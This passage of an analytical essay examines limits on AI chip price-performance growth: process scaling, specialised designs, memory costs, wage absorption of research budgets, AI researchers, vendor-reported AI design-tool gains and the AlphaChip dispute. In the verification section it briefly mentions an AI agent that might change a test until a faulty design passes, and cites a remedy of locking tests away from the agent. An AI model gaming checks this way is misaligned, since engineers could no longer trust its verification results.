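Here b, c and l are the shares of running time that depend on bandwidth, arithmetic and other delays, and each s is the factor by which that part speeds up. For language models, the shares are about 26%, 64% and 10%. Moving a chip of fixed size from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast in theory and shortens the other delays by a factor of about 2.6, but leaves bandwidth unchanged because the memory is outside the chip. The language model then runs only 2.9 times as fast. Moving from 7 to 3 nanometres makes it 1.45 times as fast.

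Wafers for newer processes also cost more. By the article's figures, a 3-nanometre wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a 12-nanometre one and 1.55 times as much as a 7-nanometre one. Moving to 3 nanometres would therefore raise the work done per dollar of wafer by about 10% from 12 nanometres, but lower it by about 6% from 7 nanometres. Buyers gain more than this, because wafers account for only part of a chip's price. Peak FLOP per dollar, the measure most forecasts use, also rises far more than the work per dollar in this model.

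The model probably exaggerates the limits of process improvements by keeping bandwidth fixed. The bandwidth of Nvidia's chips rose from 0.9 terabytes per second in the V100 to 8 in the GB200. Doubling the bandwidth in the example would have made the program run 4.7 times as fast, instead of 2.9 times. But when the model's developers used it to predict how much faster six AI programs would run on the A100 than on the V100, it overestimated the speedup for five.

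**Specialisation** could in principle substitute for a newer process. *Defying Moore* describes Galileo, a simulated 12-nanometre design that leaves out circuits AI doesn't need and moves data more efficiently. On standard AI tests, one version ran 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 in training and 2.5 times as fast in inference (running a finished model). A larger version beat the 5-nanometre H100 by only 10% in training and 40% in inference. Nobody has built either chip, and a new design also needs software that can compete with Nvidia's.

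Adding a specialised circuit to an existing chip can take little time and money. Ning and colleagues estimate that circuits for sorting or signal processing would add 1.5 to 3.5 weeks of layout and $4.6 million to $6.8 million on a 5-nanometre process. The circuits ran their tasks 3 to 56 times as fast as a simple general-purpose processor. However, AI chips already contain circuits for their most common operations, so new circuits would speed up a smaller share of the work.

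Some specialised chips improve speed at the expense of price-performance. Nvidia had a system based on Groq's inference chips in full production by August 2026, less than a year after licensing the technology. Nvidia says the system generates text almost four times as fast as the best alternative, but Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told investors that it would process less text in total and cost more per word. Customers would buy it for services where they can charge more for speed.

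It is hard to tell how much of the improvement Nvidia claims for Rubin comes from design and how much from process. The company says Rubin reduces the cost of generated text 35-fold compared with the previous generation and produces 30 times as much text per megawatt. But Nvidia's revenue per megawatt rises from about $25 million to $40 million, so a 30-fold increase in output would cut hardware costs per unit of text only about 19-fold. The two claims probably refer to different workloads. Both also include gains from a newer process, faster memory, new number formats and software, and neither is a measure of FLOP per dollar.

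Since 2016, chip designers have used up the gains from matrix units and nearly all the gains from number formats. Better use of memory and more specialised circuits can still bring gains, but these will shrink as there is less waste left to remove. Larger packages may have the most room for improvement, although the reported cancellation of the four-piece Rubin Ultra suggests that progress there won't be smooth.

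### Where a surge meets memory and packaging

A surge in research spending should affect chip design first. Money spent in late 2026 can improve the verification of chips due in 2028 and shape those due in 2029 or 2030 from the start, whereas a manufacturing process that starts development now will arrive several years later. New companies can also enter chip design without building a factory, and OpenAI already has its own chip, Jalapeño.

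But all these designs need the same scarce parts. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, and says memory prices have risen more than it expected and will rise further. It forecasts that its gross margin will fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then recover slightly when it raises its own prices.

More expensive memory can cancel out the price-performance gain from a better chip design. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, of which $10 is memory. If the price of memory doubles, the chip costs $35 to make. A seller that passes on only the extra $10 raises the price by 10%, but one that keeps its 75% margin has to charge $140. At that price, a new design with 40% more performance would be no better value than the old one was at $100.

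Slow memory also reduces the value of extra arithmetic. Using the shares of running time given above for language models, doubling arithmetic speed alone makes the program 47% faster, and doubling it again adds only 31%. Designers can respond by keeping more data on the chip, as Groq does, but on-chip memory takes up silicon that could otherwise do arithmetic.

Research can also relieve these shortages, but mostly research at memory makers and TSMC rather than at the companies that design AI chips. Faster memory needs new manufacturing processes, and larger packages need new materials and machines. Extra designers at Nvidia can specify a package with four pieces of silicon, but they still have to wait until someone can manufacture it reliably.

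## How much of a larger budget becomes extra research?

Most research spending pays people, and companies can raise a budget much faster than anyone can train an experienced chip engineer. When all chip companies have more money at once, they bid against one another for the same engineers, and part of the money goes to higher pay for work those engineers were already doing. Economists call this wage absorption. It makes real research input grow more slowly than spending, even if no two teams duplicate each other's work.

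### Why an extra engineer costs more than a salary

Suppose a company employs 1,000 engineers at $300,000 a year and wants 5% more. To attract them, it has to raise pay by 5%, and it must give its existing staff the same raise or they will leave. It then employs 1,050 engineers at $315,000 each, which adds $30.75 million to its annual payroll. Each of the 50 extra engineers therefore costs $615,000 a year, about twice the old salary.

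The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. In the example it is 1. If it has a constant value e, and the whole budget goes on pay, then

researchers ∝ spending^(e/(1+e))

| Elasticity of supply | Pay if spending doubles | Researchers if spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.59 | × 1.26 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
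| 2 | × 1.26 | × 1.59 |
| 4 | × 1.15 | × 1.74 |

The elasticity of the supply of researchers is low in the first year, when companies can hire only people who already have the skills. It rises as engineers move in from other fields and students choose degrees that prepare them for the work.

Chip research also needs test wafers, masks, machines and computers. If their prices don't change, a rise in pay increases the total cost of research by a smaller percentage. For example, if pay makes up 60% of costs and rises by 20%, research as a whole costs 12% more, so a budget 50% larger buys 34% more research. But laboratory equipment can also get scarcer in a boom.

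### Federal money and scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used the Current Population Survey, a US government survey of households, to test whether higher wages absorb research funding. He found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raises. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore an unlikely explanation.

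Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, each extra dollar bought only 67 to 77 cents' worth of research. If the amount of chip research grows as spending raised to a constant power of 0.67 to 0.77, doubling spending would buy 59% to 70% more research.

The supply of researchers in the chip industry could be more or less elastic than in Goolsbee's data. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) note in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the National Security Agency and various defence laboratories hire only US citizens for critical research, whereas chip companies recruit worldwide. But the skills chip companies need are narrow, and few people outside the industry have worked on a leading-edge process.

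The supply of research workers may also have become less responsive to pay since the 1990s. *Inelastic Supply of Innovators Monopsony Power and Creative Destruction* (2024) combines American patent applications with stock-market data for 281 industries and finds that this supply has become persistently less elastic. Higher pay would then absorb a larger share of a spending surge today than Goolsbee's figures suggest.

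Goolsbee also argues that federal spending crowds out private research, because companies without federal contracts have to pay the higher wages too. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) disputes this, citing a study in which each extra dollar of public research led companies to spend 27 cents more of their own money. Both findings can be true, because a company that keeps the same staff at higher pay spends more on research without doing more of it. Public discoveries may also make private research more worthwhile, but spending figures alone can't separate that effect from the rise in wages.

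### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biological research, went through a spending surge roughly the size of the one chip companies are now attempting. Congress raised its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. That was a 76% increase after general inflation, compared with 40% over the whole previous decade. Freeman and Van Reenen also give a figure of 66%, adjusted for the prices that biomedical laboratories pay, which rose faster than consumer prices.

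The small gap between 76% and 66% suggests that higher pay absorbed little of the money. NIH limits the salaries its grants can cover, and laboratories could hire postdocs, researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. The number of biology postdocs grew by 18%. Many of the new postdocs were born abroad, and about half of those had earned their doctorates outside the United States. But the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed.

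Between 1998 and 2003, the number of standard research grants that NIH awarded rose by 19%, far less than the 66% growth in its budget. NIH also funds other kinds of grants and its own laboratories, and it made individual grants larger, so the difference wasn't all waste. Even so, the number of independent projects clearly grew much less than the budget.

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. Biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999, and the share of the country's scientific articles that were in biology and medicine did not rise. A separate study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, and found that a grant only slightly increased the number of papers they published. These findings don't rule out an improvement in the quality of papers, and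 nobody knows how many papers would have been published without the doubling. Discoveries can also take longer than five years to appear.

When the budget stopped growing, it could not support all the new researchers. By 2007 real spending was 10.9% below its 2004 level, again adjusted for the prices laboratories pay. Experienced scientists' chance of winning a standard grant fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006, and first-time applicants' from 21% to 15%. NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their principal investigators.

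Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crash with a model that economists normally use for factories. A field needs recruits to replace the people who leave, and many more while it is growing. Suppose chip research employs 100,000 people, of whom 4% leave each year. It needs 4,000 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 150,000 in five years, it needs 14,000 in the first year and 15,600 in the fifth, and then only 6,000 a year to stay there. Universities that expanded to train 15,600 a year would suddenly be training more than twice as many people as the industry needed.

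Rapid growth also disrupts the work. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added each year, adding 50,000 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding 10,000 a year for five years.

The chip industry is less able than biology was to recruit new PhDs from abroad, so a larger share of a spending surge is likely to go into higher pay. Like biology, it is also short of senior people. Even a company that can hire twice as many graduates in a year can't find twice as many architects who have already led a design. Because chip companies pay for research out of sales, a fall in AI spending could end their surge as abruptly as Congress ended NIH's.

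### How fast research fields have grown

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson based his guess of 17% annual growth in chip research on periods when other research budgets grew quickly. The rates below exclude general inflation.

| Research spending | Period | Growth a year | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US space research | 1954–1966 | 36% | 75-fold |
| Nvidia | 2016–2021 | 19% | 2.6-fold |
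| US civilian research | 1950–1966 | 17% | 15-fold |
| ASML | 2016–2021 | 17% | 2.3-fold |
| US defence research | 1950–1962 | 15% | 6-fold |

These rates are continuous, so 17% is equivalent to 18.5% compounded once a year. Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 8% or above 35%. He describes 17% as a doubling about every three and a half years, but doubling at that rate takes about four, which suggests the guess is rough.

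Most of the examples make fast growth look easier than it would be for chips. Space research started from almost nothing, while chip research already costs about $80 billion a year. After a decade of 17% annual growth, it would cost about $440 billion a year. Nvidia and ASML could hire from other companies, but an entire industry can't. Davidson also puts TSMC's research growth at only 4% to 5% a year, and finds that in other fields the number of researchers, after adjusting for pay, typically grew by 2% to 10%.

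Covid research grew much faster still, but biologists could study the new virus with the skills and laboratories they already had. A physicist who switches to chip manufacturing needs access to a factory and colleagues who know the process.

Since 2021, the budgets of three leading companies have grown at roughly the pace Davidson guessed. The figures below come from their annual accounts. The growth rates are continuously compounded and adjusted for approximate local inflation.

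| Company | Research spending in 2021 | Research spending in 2025 | Growth a year after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5.3 billion | $18.5 billion | 27% |
| TSMC | NT$125 billion | NT$246 billion | 15% |
| ASML | €2.5 billion | €4.7 billion | 11% |

Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so its figures run to January 2022 and January 2026. The three together grew by about 20% a year. Nvidia's growth has since risen above Davidson's upper bound.

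The whole industry has grown more slowly than these three. Intel cut its research spending from $16.5 billion in 2024 to about $14 billion in 2025. Its rivals could hire some of the engineers who left, so part of the growth elsewhere was people changing employers.

Between January 2022 and January 2025, Nvidia's research workforce grew 1.7-fold, from about 16,200 to 27,100, while its annual research spending grew 2.1-fold after inflation. Goolsbee's estimates would predict almost exactly this gap. The match may be a coincidence, since spending per researcher also rises when a company buys more computers for simulation or pays staff in shares that rise sharply in value. Nvidia could also hire researchers from the rest of the industry, so the industry as a whole would probably gain fewer researchers from the same increase in spending.

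### What the figure of 157,000 missing workers counts

SEMI and McKinsey, a consultancy, project that the United States will be short of 127,000 to 157,000 semiconductor and microelectronics workers by 2030. Most of the missing workers are factory staff, so the shortage is a less severe limit on research than it sounds.

Quinn reports in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* that the industry will need about 189,000 extra workers between 2026 and 2030: 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. The analysis projects that about 62,000 will be available, leaving a gap of 127,000. The higher figure probably leaves out the roughly 31,000 workers expected from training programmes under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, since the two figures differ by about that number.

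According to 凤凰网, about 74% of the 157,000 unfilled jobs will be in manufacturing, which leaves roughly 41,000 for everything else, including chip design. Most of the engineers aren't researchers either, because factories employ many engineers to maintain machines and keep production within its limits. But some of the people developing new processes may count as manufacturing staff, so these figures don't show exactly how many of the jobs are in research.

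The projection also makes little allowance for higher pay attracting more people. Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* notes that the projected gap assumes no change in how many people the country trains. An earlier estimate, McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024), holds the share of new engineers who go into semiconductors at 3%. If better pay raised that share to 4%, a third more new engineers would join the industry each year.

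An older forecast is more useful for research because it separates workers by education. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023) projected that American chip companies would create 115,000 jobs by 2030 and fail to fill 67,000 of them. Huxiu's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026) gives the breakdown by education.

| Missing workers | Number | Usual study after school |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 26,400 | Up to 2 years |
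| Computer scientists | 13,400 | 4 years or more |
| Engineers with a bachelor's degree | 9,900 | 4 years |
| Engineers with a master's degree | 12,300 | About 6 years |
| Engineers with a doctorate | 5,100 | About 9 years |

Only 17,400 of the 67,000 are engineers with a master's degree or doctorate, the group that does most research on new processes and transistors. The association's 2026 report repeats the forecast, but employment has not grown as predicted. Huxiu points out that the industry now employs about 342,000 people in the United States, slightly fewer than in 2023. Under the forecast, it would have added about 16,000 jobs a year at an even pace. Employers may have been unable to find people, or they may have needed fewer, as Intel did.

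Engineers seem harder to find than technicians. In the McKinsey analysis, 73% of employers reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48% for technicians. Public programmes mostly address the technician shortage. The Associated Press article *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms* (2026) describes colleges adding courses ahead of expected shortages, and Quinn reports that many short courses in the field take two to eight weeks. Karsten and Koslosky deliberately limit *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) to factories.

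A research engineer takes far longer to train. Someone who starts university in 2027 could finish a master's degree in 2033. If they then spend three years designing a chip, or taking one process node from the first test wafers to production, they will finish their first project in 2036. For the next five years, almost all the extra researchers will therefore have to be people who already have degrees in engineering, physics or materials science.

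TSMC probably accounted for nearly half of the growth in Taiwan's research spending in 2025. Chuang reports that the island's total research spending rose by 8.5% that year, to NT$1.13 trillion, an increase of about NT$89 billion. TSMC raised its research budget by about NT$43 billion, and it does most of its research in Taiwan.

Taiwan's government plans to spend NT$300 billion on chip technology by 2033, including equipment for seven university institutes, according to the Taipei Times article *Taiwan steps up chip R&D, homegrown design software* (2026). That is less per year than TSMC's latest budget increase, but university laboratories can train new researchers as well as employ existing ones.

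### Hiring from abroad and from rivals

Immigration could quickly fill the US shortage of engineers with advanced degrees. According to Manufacturing USA, about 16,000 foreign engineers with a master's degree or doctorate leave the country each year, nearly as many as the 17,400 that chip companies would lack in 2030 under the older forecast. Most of those who leave probably studied something other than chips, but they could learn the work faster than a new student.

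More immigration would help American companies more than it would help computing worldwide. A graduate who returns to Taiwan and joins TSMC still works in the chip industry. Immigration adds to worldwide chip research only when the engineer would otherwise have worked in another field, or when a better laboratory makes them more productive.

The same is true of hiring from rivals. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 engineers. If one raises pay by 20% to lure 200 engineers from the other, and the other matches the raise to keep the rest, their combined payroll grows by 20% but they still have 2,000 engineers. Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq worked partly this way, since Groq's founder and other staff joined Nvidia. People who move can spread knowledge and may achieve more with a larger company's resources, but hiring them adds nobody to the industry.

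Companies may sometimes hire researchers to weaken a rival. *Defensive Hiring* argues that established companies recruit researchers partly to raise the wages potential competitors must pay, and that this works best when few extra researchers are available. Its evidence covers the American economy from 1929 to 2020, so it can't show that chip companies do this now. But chip companies have plenty of money and few people to hire, and the tactic works in those conditions.

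If chip companies double their research spending within a few years, real research input will probably rise by 50% to 70%. The 70% figure comes from Goolsbee's estimates, and the 50% figure allows for chip engineers' narrower skills and the tighter supply of researchers since the 1990s. Over ten years the increase could be larger, because higher pay would have time to attract students.

### Counting pay and duplication once each

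When higher wages absorb part of a larger budget, money moves from shareholders to engineers, and the better pay eventually attracts new people to the field. Duplicated research wastes engineers' time, and it can continue for as long as the field is crowded.

A forecaster should therefore convert spending into real research input before applying lambda. Suppose spending doubles, real input rises by 60%, and lambda is 0.5.

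| Calculation | Yearly progress |
|---|---|
| Apply lambda to spending and ignore pay | × 1.41 |
| Convert spending to real input, then apply lambda | × 1.26 |
| Convert to real input, then apply an exponent estimated from raw spending | × 1.17 |

The last row counts pay rises twice, because an exponent estimated from raw spending (0.34 in this example) already includes them.

The same mistake can occur with the research return, r. Davidson estimated r at 5.2 using spending adjusted only for general inflation. If researchers' pay and equipment prices rose 1.5 percentage points a year faster than other prices, cumulative real input grew by about 3.9% a year between 2006 and 2022 instead of 5.4%, which raises the estimate of r to 7.2. Anyone who deducts pay rises from a future surge but keeps r at 5.2 will underestimate progress.

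Davidson's guess of 17% annual growth could refer to money or to people. His historical examples measure money, but he told Kannegieter that he was often thinking about people. He justifies the guess by saying that enough people could move from fields such as finance and physics for chip research to double every three to four years. If 17% refers to money and higher pay absorbs 30% of the growth, real input grows by about 12% a year. With r at 5.2, the eventual growth rate of price-performance then falls from 88% a year to 62%. If 17% already refers to people, nothing should be deducted for pay.

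## Would AI researchers reduce the penalty and the delays?

Part of a research budget goes to higher pay because companies can't quickly find more engineers. AI systems that could do an engineer's work would ease that shortage, since a company can start another copy as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Duplication and delays are separate problems, and how much AI reduces them depends on whether it adds researchers, makes each one faster or chooses better experiments.

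### Why speed beats numbers

If AI gives a company s times as many researchers, all working in parallel at ordinary speed, yearly progress rises by a factor of s^λ under Jones's equation. If instead the company keeps the same number of researchers but each works s times faster, and nothing else holds them up, they do s years' work in one year without duplicating a larger share of it. Yearly progress then rises by a factor of s, which is s/s^λ, or s^(1−λ), times the increase from adding researchers.

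| Lambda | Progress with 1,000 times as many researchers | Progress with researchers 1,000 times as fast | Advantage of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 8 | × 1,000 | 126-fold |
| 0.5 | × 32 | × 1,000 | 32-fold |
| 2/3 | × 100 | × 1,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | × 251 | × 1,000 | 4-fold |

A commenter on Kannegieter's review argued that the Full Takeoff Model underestimates the gains from AI that speeds up existing researchers. If AI took over the coding that fills half of their time, the same people would work twice as fast, with no extra teams to duplicate work. But the model applies the exponent lambda, set at 0.7, to all research input, so doubling researchers' speed raises progress only 1.62-fold. By this argument, the model's estimate for a thousandfold increase in speed would be too low by a factor of eight.

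Faster AI usually costs more per word, as with Nvidia's Groq-based system. If AI researchers that work s times faster cost k times as much per word, a fixed budget buys s^(1−λ)/k^λ times as much progress as it would at ordinary speed. A fourfold increase in speed is therefore worth up to four times the price per word if λ is 0.5, but only up to twice the price if λ is two-thirds.

AI researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), AI agents tried to improve a language model's score on maths problems and shared their papers through a common archive. One team reached 78.2% accuracy after writing 40 papers for $92, while three teams working in parallel reached 79.8% after writing 120 papers for $280. The parallel teams reached each accuracy milestone sooner, but they sometimes tested similar ideas before they could read each other's results. Tripling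 the number of papers added just 1.6 percentage points, partly because of this duplication and partly because improvements get harder to find as scores rise.

A company could reduce duplicated work by having one AI system read every result and assign the next experiment. But copies of the same model may well produce the same first idea, and rival companies would still keep their results secret.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that AI research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers. It measures effort by how many human researchers would make the same contribution. With a lambda of 0.5, a thousandfold rise in effort would raise progress only about 32-fold, because a thousand times as many humans would duplicate some of each other's work. The paper treats smarter AI researchers as a further gain,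 and notes that exceptional human researchers can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

### When each step waits for a wafer

The advantage of thinking faster shrinks quickly once researchers have to wait for something. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computer science, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a hard upper bound on what parallel work can achieve when some steps must happen in order.

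Suppose thinking takes 40% of a project's time, and waiting for wafers, machines and test results takes 60%. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the project becomes 1/(0.4/s + 0.6) times as fast. The project is then 1.25 times as fast if thinking speed doubles, 1.56 times if it rises tenfold and 1.67 times if thinking is instant. Increasing thinking speed from ten times to a thousand times the original shortens the project by only another 6%.

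Better judgement can save as much time as faster thinking. In the earlier example, engineers had to solve six problems in order. They tested three fixes in each four-month round, and each fix had a 20% chance of working. If thinking takes 40% of each round, as assumed in the table, instant thinking shortens a round to 2.4 months.

| Change | Average time to solve all six problems |
|---|---|
| None | 49 months |
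| Thinking becomes instant | 30 months |
| Each fix has a 40% chance of working | 31 months |
| Both | 18 months |
| Instant thinking, and a working fix in every round | 14 months |

Even a perfect AI researcher would need 14 months, because it would still have to wait for six rounds of wafers. It could finish sooner only if it skipped rounds, perhaps by replacing some with simulations, or if the factory processed wafers more quickly.

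AI would make faster factories more valuable. In the 40% example, halving the wait makes a project 1.43 times faster if people do the thinking, and twice as fast if thinking is already instant. Rapidus's attempt to process urgent wafers in 15 days would therefore be worth more to a company with AI researchers than to one without.

### Laboratories and pilot lines

Many more researchers won't help much if they have nothing to run experiments on. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model calculates hardware research from capital, human labour, computing power for AI, the share of tasks AI can do and a general productivity term. Capital includes the laboratories, test machines and pilot lines (small production lines for trying out new processes) that researchers need. The model then raises the combined result to the power lambda.

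The formula it uses is a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. In a simplified form with only two inputs,

F = [a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is real research input, K is physical research capital and L is research labour, human and AI together, each measured relative to today's level. The weight a is capital's share of costs today. Rho (ρ) sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The lower this elasticity is, the sooner extra researchers run out of useful work.

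The table assumes that capital accounts for 40% of research costs and doesn't grow. The elasticities are examples, not estimates for chip research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2.2 | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| 0.7 | × 3.0 | × 7.1 | × 8.5 |
| 0.8 | × 3.4 | × 15 | × 39 |
| 1 | × 4.0 | × 63 | None |

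The rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 25 with a thousand times the labour. Today's chip companies have never had research labour grow that fast while their laboratories did not grow, so their experience provides little evidence about which row is right.

If the elasticity is 0.5 and the number of laboratories stays fixed, unlimited AI labour can raise research input at most 2.5-fold. With a lambda of 0.5, that raises yearly progress only 1.6-fold. Doubling the number of laboratories as well would raise the limit on research input to 5-fold.

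Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* works out a similar limit for the whole economy. With physical capital and technology held fixed, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold. The limit for chip research could be higher or lower. A chip designer mostly needs computers, while an engineer improving an etching step needs an etching machine, wafers and instruments to inspect the result.

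More spending can buy more of this equipment, but it takes time. Taipei Times reports that two Taiwanese research institutes plan a line for testing processes below 1 nanometre, and that a third will build a pilot line where smaller companies can try out their chips. Like Lam's planned laboratories, these lines would let AI researchers run more experiments once they are built and equipped.

### What AI already does in chip work

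Chip designers have used AI tools for years. Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of chip design software, has reported that customers used its AI optimisation tools and assistants in more than 1,000 tape-outs (I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*). Recent price-performance growth therefore already includes some help from AI, and a forecaster who adds the full benefit of AI to the trend would count part of it twice.

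The newer tools, which the main suppliers all sell, are agents that plan a task and carry it out by running other software. Engineers still rely on older, conventional software to check whether a design works, according to Downing (2026) in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Synopsys expects to make its platform of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026, as Downing reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

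Nearly all the published gains come from companies that sell the tools.

| Work | Reported gain | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design and verification | Up to 10 times the productivity on selected tasks | Cadence |
| Checking one piece of logic | Five weeks cut to less than a day | Cadence |
| Producing verified logic code | Up to 50 times faster | Synopsys |
| Layout of large blocks | Under six hours, with quality equal to or better than engineers' | Google (disputed) |
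| Lithography calculation | 40 to 60 times faster | Nvidia |
| Tuning an etching process | Half the cost, in a simulation | Lam Research |

**Logic design and verification** have some of the largest claimed speedups. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, traces the 50-fold claim to a fully autonomous verification agent that Synopsys presented in July. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns against multiplying such figures together or applying them to a whole chip, because they cover different tasks and have different baselines.

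Verification is a good target for AI because it is the bottleneck for engineers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But agents also increase the demand for simulation. Nvidia's engineers already use billions of hours of computing a year to test designs, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026). Wang points out that if agents produce more candidate designs than simulators and reviewers can check, the number of finished designs can fall.

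If an AI agent misreads a requirement, it may repeat the mistake in the test it writes, and the faulty design will pass. It might even change the test until the design passes. Wang's remedy is to keep the final tests and requirements where the agent can't edit them.

Some of the reported gains are of one AI system over another. EconoTimes' *Synopsys Says Nemotron Model Delivered 11X Token Efficiency in Chip Verification* (2026) reports that a model specially trained for verification did 11% better on a measure of test coverage than an unnamed leading model, and used its output about 11 times as efficiently. The greater efficiency makes the AI cheaper to run, but the comparison doesn't measure how much engineers' time it saves. None of these vendor figures shows whether fewer chips now need a repeat tape-out.

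**Lithography calculation** works out what pattern to put on a mask so that light, which spreads as it passes through, prints the intended shape on the wafer. When Nvidia introduced its cuLitho software in 2023, it said a mask that used to take two weeks to compute could be ready overnight. A year later it reported speedups of 40 to 60 times at TSMC. Most of that came from moving the calculation to GPUs. AI added roughly another factor of two by supplying a good first guess for the pattern. This helps most when engineers need a new mask for an experiment, but it doesn't shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory.

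**Process tuning** is a harder test for AI, because each piece of data costs time and money. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., Lam Research, 2023) compared how cheaply engineers and algorithms could find the right settings for a simulated etching machine. Engineers did better at the start, when they could use their knowledge of physics, and algorithms did better near the target. Having an experienced engineer start and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with the engineer alone. The algorithms were older statistical ones, so a current AI agent that knows the physics might be able to do the engineer's part too. The experiment covered only one process step and used no real wafers.

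### The AlphaChip dispute

The best-studied use of AI in chip design is also the most disputed. Google researchers built a system, now called AlphaChip, that learns by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, they reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), AlphaChip's developers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean point to its use in real products. Google used 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. In a blind test inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties. *Nature* investigated complaints about the original paper and in 2024 published an addendum upholding it.

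Critics reported in 2023 that their own version of the system did worse than other methods. Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had left out pre-training, in which the system first trains on other chips, and had used far less computing power. They also objected that the test chips used manufacturing processes much older than those of Google's chips.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues respond to most of these points in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, latest version late 2025). They started from the pre-trained system that Google released, ran it for longer and added designs for 7-nanometre processes. They compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Annealing gave shorter wiring in seven of nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on one timing measure in six. On the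 two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

AlphaChip also used far more computing. On one design it needed the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial tool from Cadence. But Cheng and colleagues could not test it on Google's own TPU blocks, where Google reports its best results.

Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it helps Google, since TPU engineers have little reason to accept poor layouts. But the later tests are good evidence that the released version doesn't generally beat the best alternatives. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes AlphaChip as needing too many attempts to learn, and favours systems that learn from experts' finished work.

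The dispute hardly matters for lead times, because the human experts in these tests took less than 12 hours per design. Even an instant layout would save little time in a three-year project, unless engineers repeated the step many times. Better placement could still improve price-performance by making a chip smaller or faster.

### Will development cycles fall to a third?

Wang estimates what several speedups would do to a whole project. The new duration as a fraction of the old one is

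h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …

where each w is a stage's share of the original time, each s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and h is extra time for checking the AI's work. The shares and speedups in Wang's middle scenario for a custom chip are assumptions, not measurements.

| Stage | Share of original time | Assumed speedup | Time left, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and logic design | 15% | 4 times | 3.8% |
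| Verification | 35% | 2 times | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times | 16.0% |
| Manufacturing and assembly | 20% | 1.03 times | 19.4% |
| Testing of finished chips | 10% | 1.2 times | 8.3% |
| Extra checking | | | 3.0% |

The project takes 68% as long as before, so it is 1.47 times faster. It is 1.16 times faster with Wang's cautious speedups and 2.0 times faster with the optimistic ones. Wang offers these scenarios for roughly 2027 to 2031.

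Chen (2026), an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, is much more optimistic. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen forecasts that development could take a third as long as today, and that many advanced chips could need only six to nine months. Chen bases this on project reviews, where design problems that used to take weeks or even a quarter to fix now often take days. Chen also expects test chips to come back in days instead of months, but gives no data on completed chips.

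With Wang's shares, manufacturing, testing and extra checking take 33% of a project's original time, so the project would take a third as long only if the first three stages took no time. Similarly, a third of the rough AI chip timetable given earlier is about 13 months, and first silicon and the growth to full volume already take 8 to 12. Chen's forecast is plausible for the work up to tape-out, but for the whole time until buyers can get chips in volume, it also requires much faster manufacturing and testing.

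### Forethought's case for fast progress

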